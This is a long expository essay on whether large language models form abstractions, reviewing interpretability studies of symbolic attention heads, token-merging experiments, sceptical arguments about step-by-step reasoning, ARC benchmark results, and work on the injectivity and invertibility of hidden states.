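Models trained on ordinary text can also solve this puzzle. Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this type in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that language models use to solve them. One of their prompts contains the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the unfinished "ks ixe", for which the answer is "ks". They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, which got 95% right after two examples.

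Each layer of a language model runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work one after another.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third item of each example. At the second "iac", they match the token with the first "iac". What they pass on is mainly the position of the match, with little about the token itself. At the second "ptest" they produce much the same output, which amounts to "same as the first item". The paper writes this as the variable A. In an ABB example, the match would be with the second item, and the output would be B.
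2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in intermediate layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third place in both examples, where they find A each time, and predict that the missing item is also an A.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They use A as a pointer to the first place in the unfinished example and fetch "ks".

To test the first stage, the researchers paired this prompt with a second one that follows the ABB rule: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". Its examples end in the same tokens as those in the first prompt, and its answer is also "ks". They recorded the output of the model's heads at the third item of each example in the second prompt, then inserted it at the same places in the first. If the heads carried only the tokens "iac" and "ptest", nothing should change. If they carry the variable, the model should treat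 the first prompt as ABB and its answer should move towards "ixe", which is not the right answer to either prompt. A small set of heads in early layers produced this shift.

This design avoids two of the problems with substitution tests, because the inserted state comes from a real prompt and the model can't reach "ixe" by copying the answer from the other prompt. However, the paper's measure doesn't count how often the answer changes. It is

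s = [f*(new) − f*(old)] − [f(new) − f(old)]

where f is the model's raw score for a token before the swap, f* is the score afterwards, and "old" and "new" are the two answers, here "ks" and "ixe". Suppose "ks" scores 10 and "ixe" 8 before the swap, and 9.5 and 8.5 after it. Then s is 1, but the model still answers "ks". A positive s shows that a head influences the answer in the expected direction, and one head among thousands may not decide it alone.

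Removing heads gave a clearer result. When the team removed heads from any one group, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same effect.

The model doesn't seem to be merely copying. Earlier research had found induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current token and repeat whatever came after it. Yang and colleagues compared induction heads with the heads they had identified and found almost no overlap, with a correlation of 0.11 between the scores that identify each kind. Literal copying would be of little use here anyway, since "ks" hasn't occurred before the unfinished example.

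The variables aren't perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two groups of heads still contains some information about the particular tokens. But a simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens identified the rule on an entirely different set with more than 98% accuracy. In information bottleneck terms, the output contains the information needed for later computation, along with some unnecessary detail.

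The team tested 13 models from four families. With ten examples, all except the GPT-2 models solved the puzzle almost perfectly, and every model that solved it had the three groups of heads in the same order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust abstraction heads. Small size alone doesn't prevent these heads from developing, because Li and Webb's own models had the same design as the smallest GPT-2 and did develop them. However, a model that trains on one puzzle can devote its whole capacity to it. Li and Webb's models lacked the other two groups of heads and instead applied the rule by a kind of rotation of their internal state, so similar behaviour doesn't imply the same mechanism throughout.

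Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string puzzles and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. But individual heads' scores on verbal analogies correlated weakly or even negatively with their scores on the other tasks. The model seems to use the same strategy with partly different heads, which is less general than using one mechanism for every kind of rule.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a similar swap with a fact. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal features that represent Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with the features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude had evidently reached an intermediate conclusion that the next step depended on. But "Texas" here is only a running state, because it doesn't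 help to find the capital of any other state.

### Where rules appear, and whether they help

Several studies try to locate such representations in particular layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* argues that middle layers hold rules. It used pairs of sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern without sharing a word. It trained a classifier on what each layer adds for sequences in one vocabulary, then tested whether the classifier could identify the pattern in the other. The classifier did best in the middle layers, and in roughly the same layers it became harder to recover which word the model had just seen. The second result matters because a layer that simply held more information of every kind would make both tasks easier.

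The same study ranked attention heads by how much they combine information, then removed heads from one model, Google's Gemma3-12B-IT. Removing the heads that combine the most reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing the heads that mainly preserve information reduced it the least. The ranking is less secure than the test with two vocabularies because it is based on text that models generated for ten school maths questions and reduces each head's output to a single number per token.

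Emily Cheng and Richard Antonello argued in 2024, before these experiments, that middle layers abstract. Their evidence was indirect, in that middle layers predict people's brain activity as they process language better than the last layers do. Direct interventions have since made that comparison less important.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper, places the representations that a model can report in a band of intermediate layers, as *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes in commenting on it. This agrees with the previous finding about location, but a representation that a model can report need not be general, or shorter than the material it came from.

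These studies provide little evidence on whether a model works out a hidden rule and then acts on it. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with a game. The player sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", answers left or right, and learns at once how much money the answer earned. A wrong answer earns nothing. From time to time, all the correct answers swap sides without warning. A player who has stored four separate associations then has to relearn each word, while one who has understood that the answers swap together can tell from one mistake on "baf" that the answer for "zir" has changed too.

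Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the first trial after that mistake. In these sessions, accuracy recovered after one error to more than 90% for people and about 80% for models, but such sessions were much rarer among models. The openly available models, from the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families, showed inference in only 16.2% of sessions before any further training, and larger models did so more often. These models are no longer recent, but the low figure shows that a model can be capable of a general solution and still not use it most of the time.

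The sessions also differed inside the models. The team trained a classifier on two of the words to tell from a model's hidden states which of the two sets of answers was in force, then tested it on the other two words. It scored 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in the rest. The word itself could be identified about 99% of the time in both. So the signal for the current set of answers carried over from one word to another better in sessions with inference, and this difference was greatest in the higher layers.

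Two interventions suggest that the signal matters. When Zeng and Wang trained the models on other sequences from the same kind of game, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. The signal also became more consistent, although they hadn't trained for consistency. In the second intervention, they trained the models only to make the signal consistent across words, answers and rewards, not to predict the game, and the share rose to 43.2%. Applying this constraint to the higher layers raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the lower layers, but that difference could be due to chance.

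To make the signal consistent, the training procedure in the second intervention needs information the model is supposed to infer, namely which set of answers applied on each trial. Some of the gain may come from that information. The result still supports a link between the form of a representation and what the model can do with it, but it doesn't show that a model would develop the same form without the intervention.

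The studies disagree about which layers matter. Yang and colleagues place the first variables in early layers, while Zeng and Wang find their signal mainly in higher ones. Some of this difference probably comes from the tasks, since noticing that two tokens match takes less processing than working out from a history of rewards that the rules have changed. A model therefore doesn't abstract in any single layer, and "middle layers" is a rough summary of where rules become easiest to detect.

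### Evidence that models keep working on tokens

If models build short summaries as text passes through their layers, then at some depth they should be able to work without the separate tokens. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tested this by merging tokens inside the model. A tokeniser might split "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al". At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced the vectors for these fragments with a single vector, such as their average, and ran the remaining layers on the result. In other runs they merged whole phrases. The models had to name the word that fits a definition, or give a synonym or a more general term. The researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly without merging, so every wrong answer was due to the merging.

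The following table shows the share of correct answers lost on the definition task when the team merged word fragments. Depth is the point in the stack of layers where the team merged them.

| Depth | Llama3-8B, average of the fragments | Llama3-8B, last fragment only | Gemma-2B, average of the fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0% | 100.0% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 94.6% | 16.2% |
| 75% | 3.4% | 60.4% | 31.0% |
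| 100% | 1.8% | 8.4% | 10.6% |

Merging phrases did more damage, especially on the tasks with synonyms and general terms. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models don't build up meaning steadily from fragments to words to phrases, but still rely on individual tokens well into the intermediate layers. They attribute this to training, which rewards only the final prediction, so earlier layers can pass token-level detail along for later layers to combine. Tokenisers are also built so that neighbouring tokens repeat little of each other's information, which means that merging two tokens loses more.

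The figures only partly support that conclusion. Llama3-8B still gave about 94% of its correct answers when the fragments of a word were averaged a quarter of the way through its layers, so by then it needed little of the detail that separates them. The large losses in the middle column come from a much harsher test, discarding every fragment but the last. The paper also says that larger models are more fragile, but its results include an exception, since performance fell more in the 3-billion-parameter Llama3 than in the 8-billion one.

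The paper's control experiments also give mixed evidence. After further training on the task, Llama3-3B's accuracy was 68.9% when the team merged the fragments of words at a quarter of the model's depth, and 39.0% when they merged tokens at random. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a sign that the losses come from disturbing linguistic structure. But it also means that the model is more accurate when the merged tokens belong to one word, as one would expect if it already treated words as units to some extent. In another control, the team kept the sequence at its original length by repeating the merged vector in every position it had replaced. Accuracy fell to 3.0%, even though the content was the same. An unusual arrangement can evidently disable a model without removing any information, so it may also have caused part of the loss in the main experiment.

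### How far the findings conflict

The evidence for variables can be reconciled with the evidence for tokens. After the model has determined that the missing item is an A, its retrieval heads still need the individual tokens to retrieve "ks". Merging "ks" and "ixe" at that point would leave the pointer without a definite target, and the model would fail even if it had represented the rule perfectly. Sensitivity to merging therefore doesn't show that a model has no abstractions.

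The experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Zeng and Wang both found the general signal alongside information about particular tokens, which counts against the stronger claim that the abstraction replaces the detail inside the model. Hidden states may even preserve enough to reconstruct the whole input. Later layers are better described as receiving the original material with a short summary added. The two sets of experiments also test different abilities. A model could be good at detecting that one arbitrary token repeats another and poor at combining an adjective and a noun into one stable unit, or the reverse.

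The variable A goes further than a partial total, because the model applies a rule drawn from "iac" and "ptest" to "ks", which appears in neither example. Similarly, with the made-up words, one mistake on "baf" leads the model to correct its answer for "zir". But A is also not yet a reusable result, because the next prompt may follow ABB, and the model then has to work out the rule again from new examples. If the prompt contained only "ks ixe", the model would have no basis for choosing between ABA and ABB.

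The heads that compare, predict and retrieve do last from one prompt to the next, because training put them into the weights, and they work for tokens that the model has never seen together. They correspond to knowing how to look for a cycle in the letter puzzle, while A corresponds to the particular cycle found in one table. The ABA and ABB experiments keep the examples in the prompt throughout, so they can't show whether a model would keep the rule without them and use it on a different problem.

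## The case that language models only segment

A sceptic can accept every result about rules in hidden states and still doubt that a model abstracts while it works through a long problem. The model might write thousands of tokens by repeatedly choosing the next small step and writing it down, without doing anything more general.

### How far small steps could go

Suppose a model has to multiply 347 by 86. It writes 347 × 80 = 27,760, then 347 × 6 = 2,082, and then the sum, 29,842. Training text contains many calculations of each kind, so every step is familiar even if this particular product never occurred there. Whether the model handles a familiar step with a rule or by similarity to stored examples is a separate question. Because the partial products are written down, the model only has to add them, and it finishes without learning anything new about multiplication.

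The sceptic extends this to much harder problems, arguing that a long proof or a large program also consists of steps that resemble steps in the training data. The model's skill is in dividing the problem into familiar pieces. On this view, a better model divides problems better and makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't form new general results.

The loop that generates the text seems to support this. In the formula S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), each round only appends. After a model writes three pages to find that a sequence repeats every six moves, its context contains both the pages and the conclusion, all as tokens. No step in the loop labels the conclusion as worth keeping or removes the pages. Compaction removes text, but the harness starts it when the context fills up, whether or not the model has found anything general. Developers can also train a model to shorten its reasoning, but that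 is an addition to ordinary generation.

However, a mathematician's notebook also keeps all the working, even when the mathematician has proved a theorem. The test of abstraction is whether later steps rely on the theorem alone. A model can likewise attend to its conclusion and largely ignore the pages before it. So a model can use the loop to solve problems purely by segmenting them, but it doesn't have to.

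A sceptic may be claiming either that models don't abstract by default, meaning without training or prompting aimed at it, or that they cannot abstract, whatever the training. The same experiment can support the weaker claim and count against the stronger one, for example if a model abstracts only after special training.

### Moving between levels of a problem

habryka and dxu, in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”* (2024), discussed the question before training in long reasoning had become common. They are two users of LessWrong, an internet forum. One of them described problem-solving as moving up and down a "ladder of abstraction". A person zooms in on a difficult part, solves it, and uses what they learned to fill a gap in the larger problem. This seemed harder for a language model, and was one reason to suspect that models trained as they were then might not reach general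 human ability.

habryka traced the difficulty to training. A model's initial training minimises

−Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_1, x_2 and so on are the tokens of an existing text. When the model predicts token 4,000, the 3,999 tokens before it come from the writer, never from the model. Suppose it would help to restate the question at that point. People learn to do this in their heads, so the restatement often doesn't appear on the page. The model then pays a penalty for giving it a high probability, and never finds out that it would have made later tokens easier to predict. habryka called such a system a 1-token reasoner, in contrast to an n-token reasoner, whose training would score a whole stretch of its own output.

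This argument applies to written notes, not to hidden states. Attention connects each token to later ones, so training does reward a hidden state for helping with a later prediction.

dxu doubted that training on short stretches would limit a model to short reasoning. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games, trained on searches of 800 positions each, yet it plays better when it can search more. habryka and dxu also agreed that a little reinforcement learning might supply the missing restatements. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer and training makes successful answers more likely, so an early note can get credit for a later success. habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples might be enough.

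Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. At the time of the dialogue, AI systems could not yet solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although habryka thought they weren't far off. They reached gold-medal level in 2025. The dialogue's worry about long reasoning is therefore much weaker now, but part of it still applies. Reinforcement learning usually scores one problem at a time, so a note that records a running state can earn reward as well as a reusable result can, whether or not the note would help with the next problem.

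### Having to predict every detail

Another objection, about what a model has to predict, appears in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs the company AMI Labs, argues that science works by finding a representation that leaves out unpredictable detail and using that representation to make predictions. Generative models, including language models, are trained to predict every detail of the input.

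His example is the gas law, PV = nRT, which gives a gas's pressure P from its volume V, amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. The law ignores all of these numbers. LeCun's proposed alternative to generative models trains an encoder E, which produces the representation, together with a predictor P. In simplified form, training reduces the error

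‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the system observes and y is what it has to predict. Because the error compares representations, E can drop details of y that nobody could predict. But if E gives the same output for everything, the error is zero and the representation is useless. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty. A language model can't escape its task this way, because it has to predict the actual tokens.

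LeCun concedes that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" in language. The number of words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability, but nobody knows how to do this for all possible frames of a video. His argument is therefore mainly about modelling the physical world, and it doesn't imply that a model cannot abstract over text. His complaint that language models need training for every situation they may meet supports the sceptic's case more directly. He says they can seem ignorant of a basic notion because they never trained on a particular version of the question.

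A sceptic could apply the objection about detail to text by pointing out that training penalises errors of wording and errors of content in the same way. If a model gives "so" and "hence" a probability of one half each, its loss is one bit whichever comes next. Its loss is also one bit if it gives "+" and "−" one half each in a formula, although only the choice of sign affects the answer. Training therefore favours keeping information about wording, but a model can keep that information and still represent the rule separately, as Li and Webb's small models did.

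In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that a language model is a degenerate case of a world model, which predicts how the state of the world changes. Dubois concludes that one can lead continuously to the other, and rejects the choice LeCun presents between them.

### Borrowed abstractions and familiar subjects

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, call abstraction the missing component in how developers build language models. They argue that standard training rarely produces abstractions, though developers have largely assumed that more data and larger models would. A model trained on texts from one field picks up the field's terminology, facts and style, but not necessarily the concepts that experts recombine to solve new problems. They see models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people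 had already built rigorous abstractions. For other fields, they propose writing such abstractions out, for instance as networks of facts linked by named relations, and generating training problems from them.

This position paper relies on other researchers' experiments to argue for its own programme. It supports only the weaker claim, because Belova and colleagues accept that current networks can learn structure that can be recombined, given the right data and training set-up. Li and Webb's results on varied training data agree with this. The exception for mathematics and programming also matters, because a model that reasons well with abstractions people have made is doing more than segmenting, even if it has made none of its own.

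Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), who organise a puzzle competition, argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that the reasoning of current AI systems is tied to their knowledge. The competition's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, each with its own rule. In their view, current systems can reliably automate a task when the training data cover the subject well enough and the task provides a way to check answers. Human reasoning, they say, doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way.

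Part of their evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The team gave the model grids as arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the benchmark does. It had evidently learned about these puzzles in training, though the team can't say how much this helped.

Reported gains are also large for harnesses that make a model propose, check and revise solutions. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, one such harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. This fits the sceptic's account, because the improvement came from more attempts and more checking, with no change to the model's weights. But we would also expect this improvement if a failed check led the model to a better rule.

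Another entry shows that solving some of these puzzles doesn't require broad knowledge. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts untrained on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of it, following the minimum description length principle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. CompressARC isn't a language model, so its success doesn't show how language models solve such puzzles.

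Later results show that language models can solve the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues can answer that models had by then learned a lot about this kind of puzzle. They also grant that reasoning systems can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. But if a model's success is the only evidence that its training covered a subject, no success could count against that answer. A fair test needs problems of a new kind. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to provide them, and scores on it also rose steeply in 2026.

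### Stating the general form of a problem

Two studies of school mathematics test more directly whether models can state a problem's general form, and their results seem to conflict. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) trained small models to turn word problems into formulas. Suppose Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. A larger model first replaces the numbers with the symbols in0 and in1. The model in training then splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in words and symbols, including the formula in0 + in1 = out0 for Jung's age. A script extracts the formulas, and an equation solver puts the numbers back in. The formula is a modest reusable result, since it works for any two people and any ages.

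The team trained other copies to write the formulas without sub-questions or explanations, to see how much the surrounding words mattered. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for both versions and for an ordinary chain of thought, for which the team gave the original model eight worked examples instead of this training.

| Model and test | Formulas with written context | Formulas only | Ordinary chain of thought |
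|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, new names and numbers | 44.6 | 23.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, irrelevant facts added | 36.5 | 16.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, new names and numbers | 90.2 | 69.3 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, irrelevant facts added | 82.3 | 55.1 | 76.3 |

When they wrote only the formulas, both models scored more than 20 points lower on questions with new names and numbers, and did much worse than with an ordinary chain of thought. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because most reasoning text in training data is in natural language. The shorter format also gives a model fewer rounds of computation before it answers, which could explain part of the drop.

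Most people would also need written intermediate steps to work out the formula for a five-step word problem, and that doesn't show that they can't abstract. The AbstRaL result is therefore good evidence that these models have trouble reaching the general form directly, but weak evidence that they don't reach it at all.

The rest of the study counts against the claim that models cannot abstract. With written context, the 7B model scored 91.0% on 100 original questions and 90.2% on versions with new names and numbers. With an ordinary chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.7%. Training it to imitate correct formulas wasn't enough, since without reinforcement learning it reached only 78.5% on the new versions. The team rewarded correct answers and also formulas close to the right one:

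r = r_max × (1 − edits / length of the longer formula)

r_max is the largest possible reward, and "edits" is the number of symbols that would have to be changed, added or removed. If the model writes in0 − in1 = out0 instead of in0 + in1 = out0, one of the five symbols is wrong and the reward is 0.8 r_max. When the team removed this reward and kept the reward for correct answers, accuracy was 83.2%. The models could learn to abstract more reliably, but they needed training aimed at it.

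*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models formulate a problem separately from how well they calculate the answer. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour, and the model has to work out what she earns in 50 minutes. It must find the expression 12 × (50/60) and then evaluate it to get 10. The paper also tested versions with letters in place of the numbers, where the right answer was x × (y/60). Without written working, models made fewer errors in formulating problems than in calculating.

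The team then let four models write out their reasoning. On average, accuracy rose by 62.8 percentage points on whole problems and 58.7 on calculation alone. Accuracy in writing the expression rose by 17.6 points with numbers and only 6.7 with letters. A wrong final answer may therefore come from poor arithmetic even when the model understood the general form. But the models also made mistakes in writing the expression with letters, which Llama-3 8B got right 45.7% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B 76.8%.

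The studies conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues found that written reasoning improved the symbolic formulations of Qwen2.5 7B by 13.2 points. In AbstRaL, written context added about 21 points to the score of a related model of the same size, which still got roughly 70% of answers right with formulas alone. The studies also used different formats, and AbstRaL checked the final number while Cheng and colleagues had another model judge the expression. Written reasoning improved symbolic formulation by only about one point in the two largest models Cheng and colleagues tested, so the need for written context may shrink as models grow.

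Cheng and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3 8B as it answered simple problems without writing out its steps. Information about the operation reached the last token's hidden state around layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. They then took the internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y and inserted it into one whose answer was 5 + 3. The model computed 5 − 3 and gave 2 instead of 8. Its representation of subtraction was therefore separate enough from the original problem to work with new numbers.

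This analysis covers only problems of one or two steps because models often fail longer ones without written working. The sceptic could therefore still be right about long solutions, where a model may formulate each small step in general terms internally but depend on the text to connect the steps.

### Learning the same thing several times

According to the argument from capacity, a model with limited capacity should learn one general rule rather than many separate cases. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found conditions in which models didn't do this. They copied a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens up to eight times and gave each copy its own token numbers. A passage could then appear in any of the vocabularies, like English text written in up to eight codes with no symbols in common. The best solution would be to learn English once and apply it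 to every code.

Howe and Wingate measured how many more training steps a model with several vocabularies needed to predict text as well as a model with one. A 41.9-million-parameter model with eight vocabularies needed five times as many steps, and its predictions were still worse at the end of training. Both the extra training and the final gap in prediction grew with the number of vocabularies, and the gap appeared in models of six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. The models used up capacity by learning the same structure more than once.

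A solution shared across vocabularies was possible, but training from the usual random start didn't produce one. When Howe and Wingate instead gave each token the same starting vector in every vocabulary, the model learned as efficiently as one with a single vocabulary, even though training could have made the copies diverge. A 14.7-million-parameter model that was shown the same passage in two vocabularies learned to translate between them almost perfectly, but for most numbers of vocabularies this hardly improved its predictions elsewhere. The translations helped substantially only with eight vocabularies.

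The study measures how well training in one form of presentation helps with another. It doesn't test chains of thought, or whether a model can draw a conclusion from its own working. A model could learn perfectly general rules of grammar in each vocabulary and still have to learn them eight times. The separate vocabularies also remove clues that real languages share, such as names and numerals.

Experiments with more natural data gave similar results in small models. Early in training on English and Chinese Wikipedia, models with one tokeniser for both languages did little better than models with completely separate vocabularies. In another experiment, a 35-million-parameter model learned facts about 15,000 invented people. It recalled 83.8% of the facts when it trained only on biographies. When it also trained on questions and answers about the same facts, recall from biographies fell to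 18.8%, though it answered the questions almost perfectly. Recall was 51.5% when the two formats had separate vocabularies, so here the formats interfered more when they shared one. Howe and Wingate ran most of their other experiments only once, and they accept that the effect may disappear in larger models.

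## Whether abstraction requires losing detail

An abstraction keeps what later work needs and leaves out the rest. In theory, almost every language model gives each prompt a different hidden state, so someone who could read that state exactly could recover the whole prompt, including details that don't affect the answer. If leaving something out means destroying the information, such a model never abstracts in its hidden states, however well it handles ABA patterns.

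### Why different prompts get different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's state in the final layer when a model with weights θ reads the prompt s. The theorem states that, with probability one,

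s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts that fit into the context window. It assumes that training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and takes a finite number of gradient descent steps (small adjustments that reduce the error) with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the network's operations are real-analytic, which means that near every point a power series describes them exactly. In the paper, which Nikolaou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, and all met this last condition.

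The proof takes two prompts and considers

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the model gives both prompts the same state. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Here h can't be zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. For example, an attention head at the last token can attend almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ and copy what it finds there. The weights that confuse the prompts therefore have no volume, and a random draw misses them with probability one. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into one without. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result covers all pairs at once. Exceptions exist, but someone has to build them deliberately,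 for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

The theorem gives no minimum distance between the states, and it applies to exact numbers, whereas computers round. A state made of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, a typical size for a model with 8 billion parameters, can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, possible prompts outnumber possible states once they exceed about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a state, though nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) constructs pairs of sequences whose last-token states get closer as the sequences grow, until the computer can no longer represent the difference.

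Ordinary text doesn't seem to cause such collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and Python code, and found no identical states among about 5 billion pairs in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

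Another of their tests bears more directly on abstraction. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens and followed each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage was about, so a good summary for predicting it would leave the passage out. But the states remained distinct, and in Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance between them rose from 0.046 in the first layer to 6.227 in the last. Traces of the passages therefore reached the final layer, whose output serves only to predict the next token. The rise doesn't show that the passages mattered more in later layers, because distances also rise if the vectors get longer.

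### Recovering the prompt in practice

The team's recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states at every position in one layer, not just the state at the last position. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". SIPIT runs the model on each of the three letters, and the first recorded state matches the one for "a". It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and the second state matches the one for "ab". A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average.

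If only the last state is known, trying every possible prompt would take up to V^T trials, about 10^94 here instead of about a million. The theorem guarantees that only the right prompt will match, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding it efficiently to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, show that recovering a prompt depends heavily on the search, even when the states at every position are available. Their method adjusts an artificial token vector until GPT-2 Small produces the recorded state, then looks for a real token nearby. On 10-token web prompts, it recovered 66.9% exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison of the two methods and was at least 27 times faster. Their method failed most often on "the", the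 comma, "and" and "of", whose vectors have many close neighbours. The states evidently contained the information, so these failures came from the search. The study covers one small, old model and very short prompts.

Recovery from the last state alone is much less complete. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that passes a single last-token state to another language model, which tries to write out the original text. This method recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. With longer passages, it recovered a smaller share of the wording but preserved the meaning relatively well. A better decoder might recover more, so these results don't measure everything the state contains, but they suggest that the topic is much easier to read from the state than the exact words.

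### Why exact information cannot measure abstraction

The mutual information between a prompt X and a state Z is

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the prompt, in bits, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the state. The same prompt always produces the same state, and if the model is injective, the state identifies the prompt. H(X|Z) is then zero, so

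I(X;Z) = H(X)

If eight prompts are equally likely, the prompt carries 3 bits and so does the state. In Shannon's sense, the model has compressed nothing.

The theorem also covers untrained models, whose weights are random. An untrained model and a trained one therefore have the same I(X;Z). They also have the same I(Z;Y) for any later text Y, because the state is as informative as the prompt. These are the two terms of the information bottleneck formula, so exact mutual information can't show what training has achieved. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly argues that a deterministic model's hidden states contain no information that the input lacks, so what matters is how the model organises and uses that input's information.

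### Training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, nevertheless describe training as lossy compression, in which a model retains what helps it predict and forgets the rest. Their measure is much coarser than exact mutual information. They reduce each token's hidden state to its direction and compare it with 100 random reference directions. A standard formula turns the similarities into 100 shares that add up to one, with larger shares for closer directions. They average these shares over the tokens in 10,000 web texts and compute the entropy of the average, H(Z). Then they do the same using only the states that belong to one particular token or short sequence x, which gives H(Z|X = x). Their estimate, averaged over layers, is

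I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X = x)

Most long contexts occur only once, so the team limits the context, X, to at most four tokens, and it limits the text that follows, Y, to the same length.

The team followed OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters through training. In the two larger models, the estimated information about the following text rose first. Later, as the prediction error levelled off, the information about the preceding text fell, and the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) moved towards 1, which the team treats as optimal compression. The smallest model completed the first phase but later drifted away from this optimum. The 75 finished open-weight models that the team also examined broadly approached the optimum. Across 47 models, the ratio correlated with benchmark scores (r = 0.52), but models from the same family share data and design, so they aren't independent cases.

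This estimate can fall even if the exact map loses nothing. Suppose there are two reference directions and two equally likely tokens. Early in training, one token's state has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other's has 0.1 and 0.9. The average shares, 0.5 and 0.5, have an entropy of 1 bit, and each token's own shares have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The estimate is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the states later move close together, with shares of 0.51 and 0.49 for one token and 0.49 and 0.51 for the other, the estimate drops to about 0.0003 bits. The exact figure is 1 bit both times because the states still differ.

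Conklin and colleagues claim only to compare models on the same data, not to measure the true entropy. Their "forgetting" therefore means that differences become harder to see at a limited resolution. When X is the current token alone, the estimated information about X can also fall because that token's states vary more between contexts, which adds information about the context.

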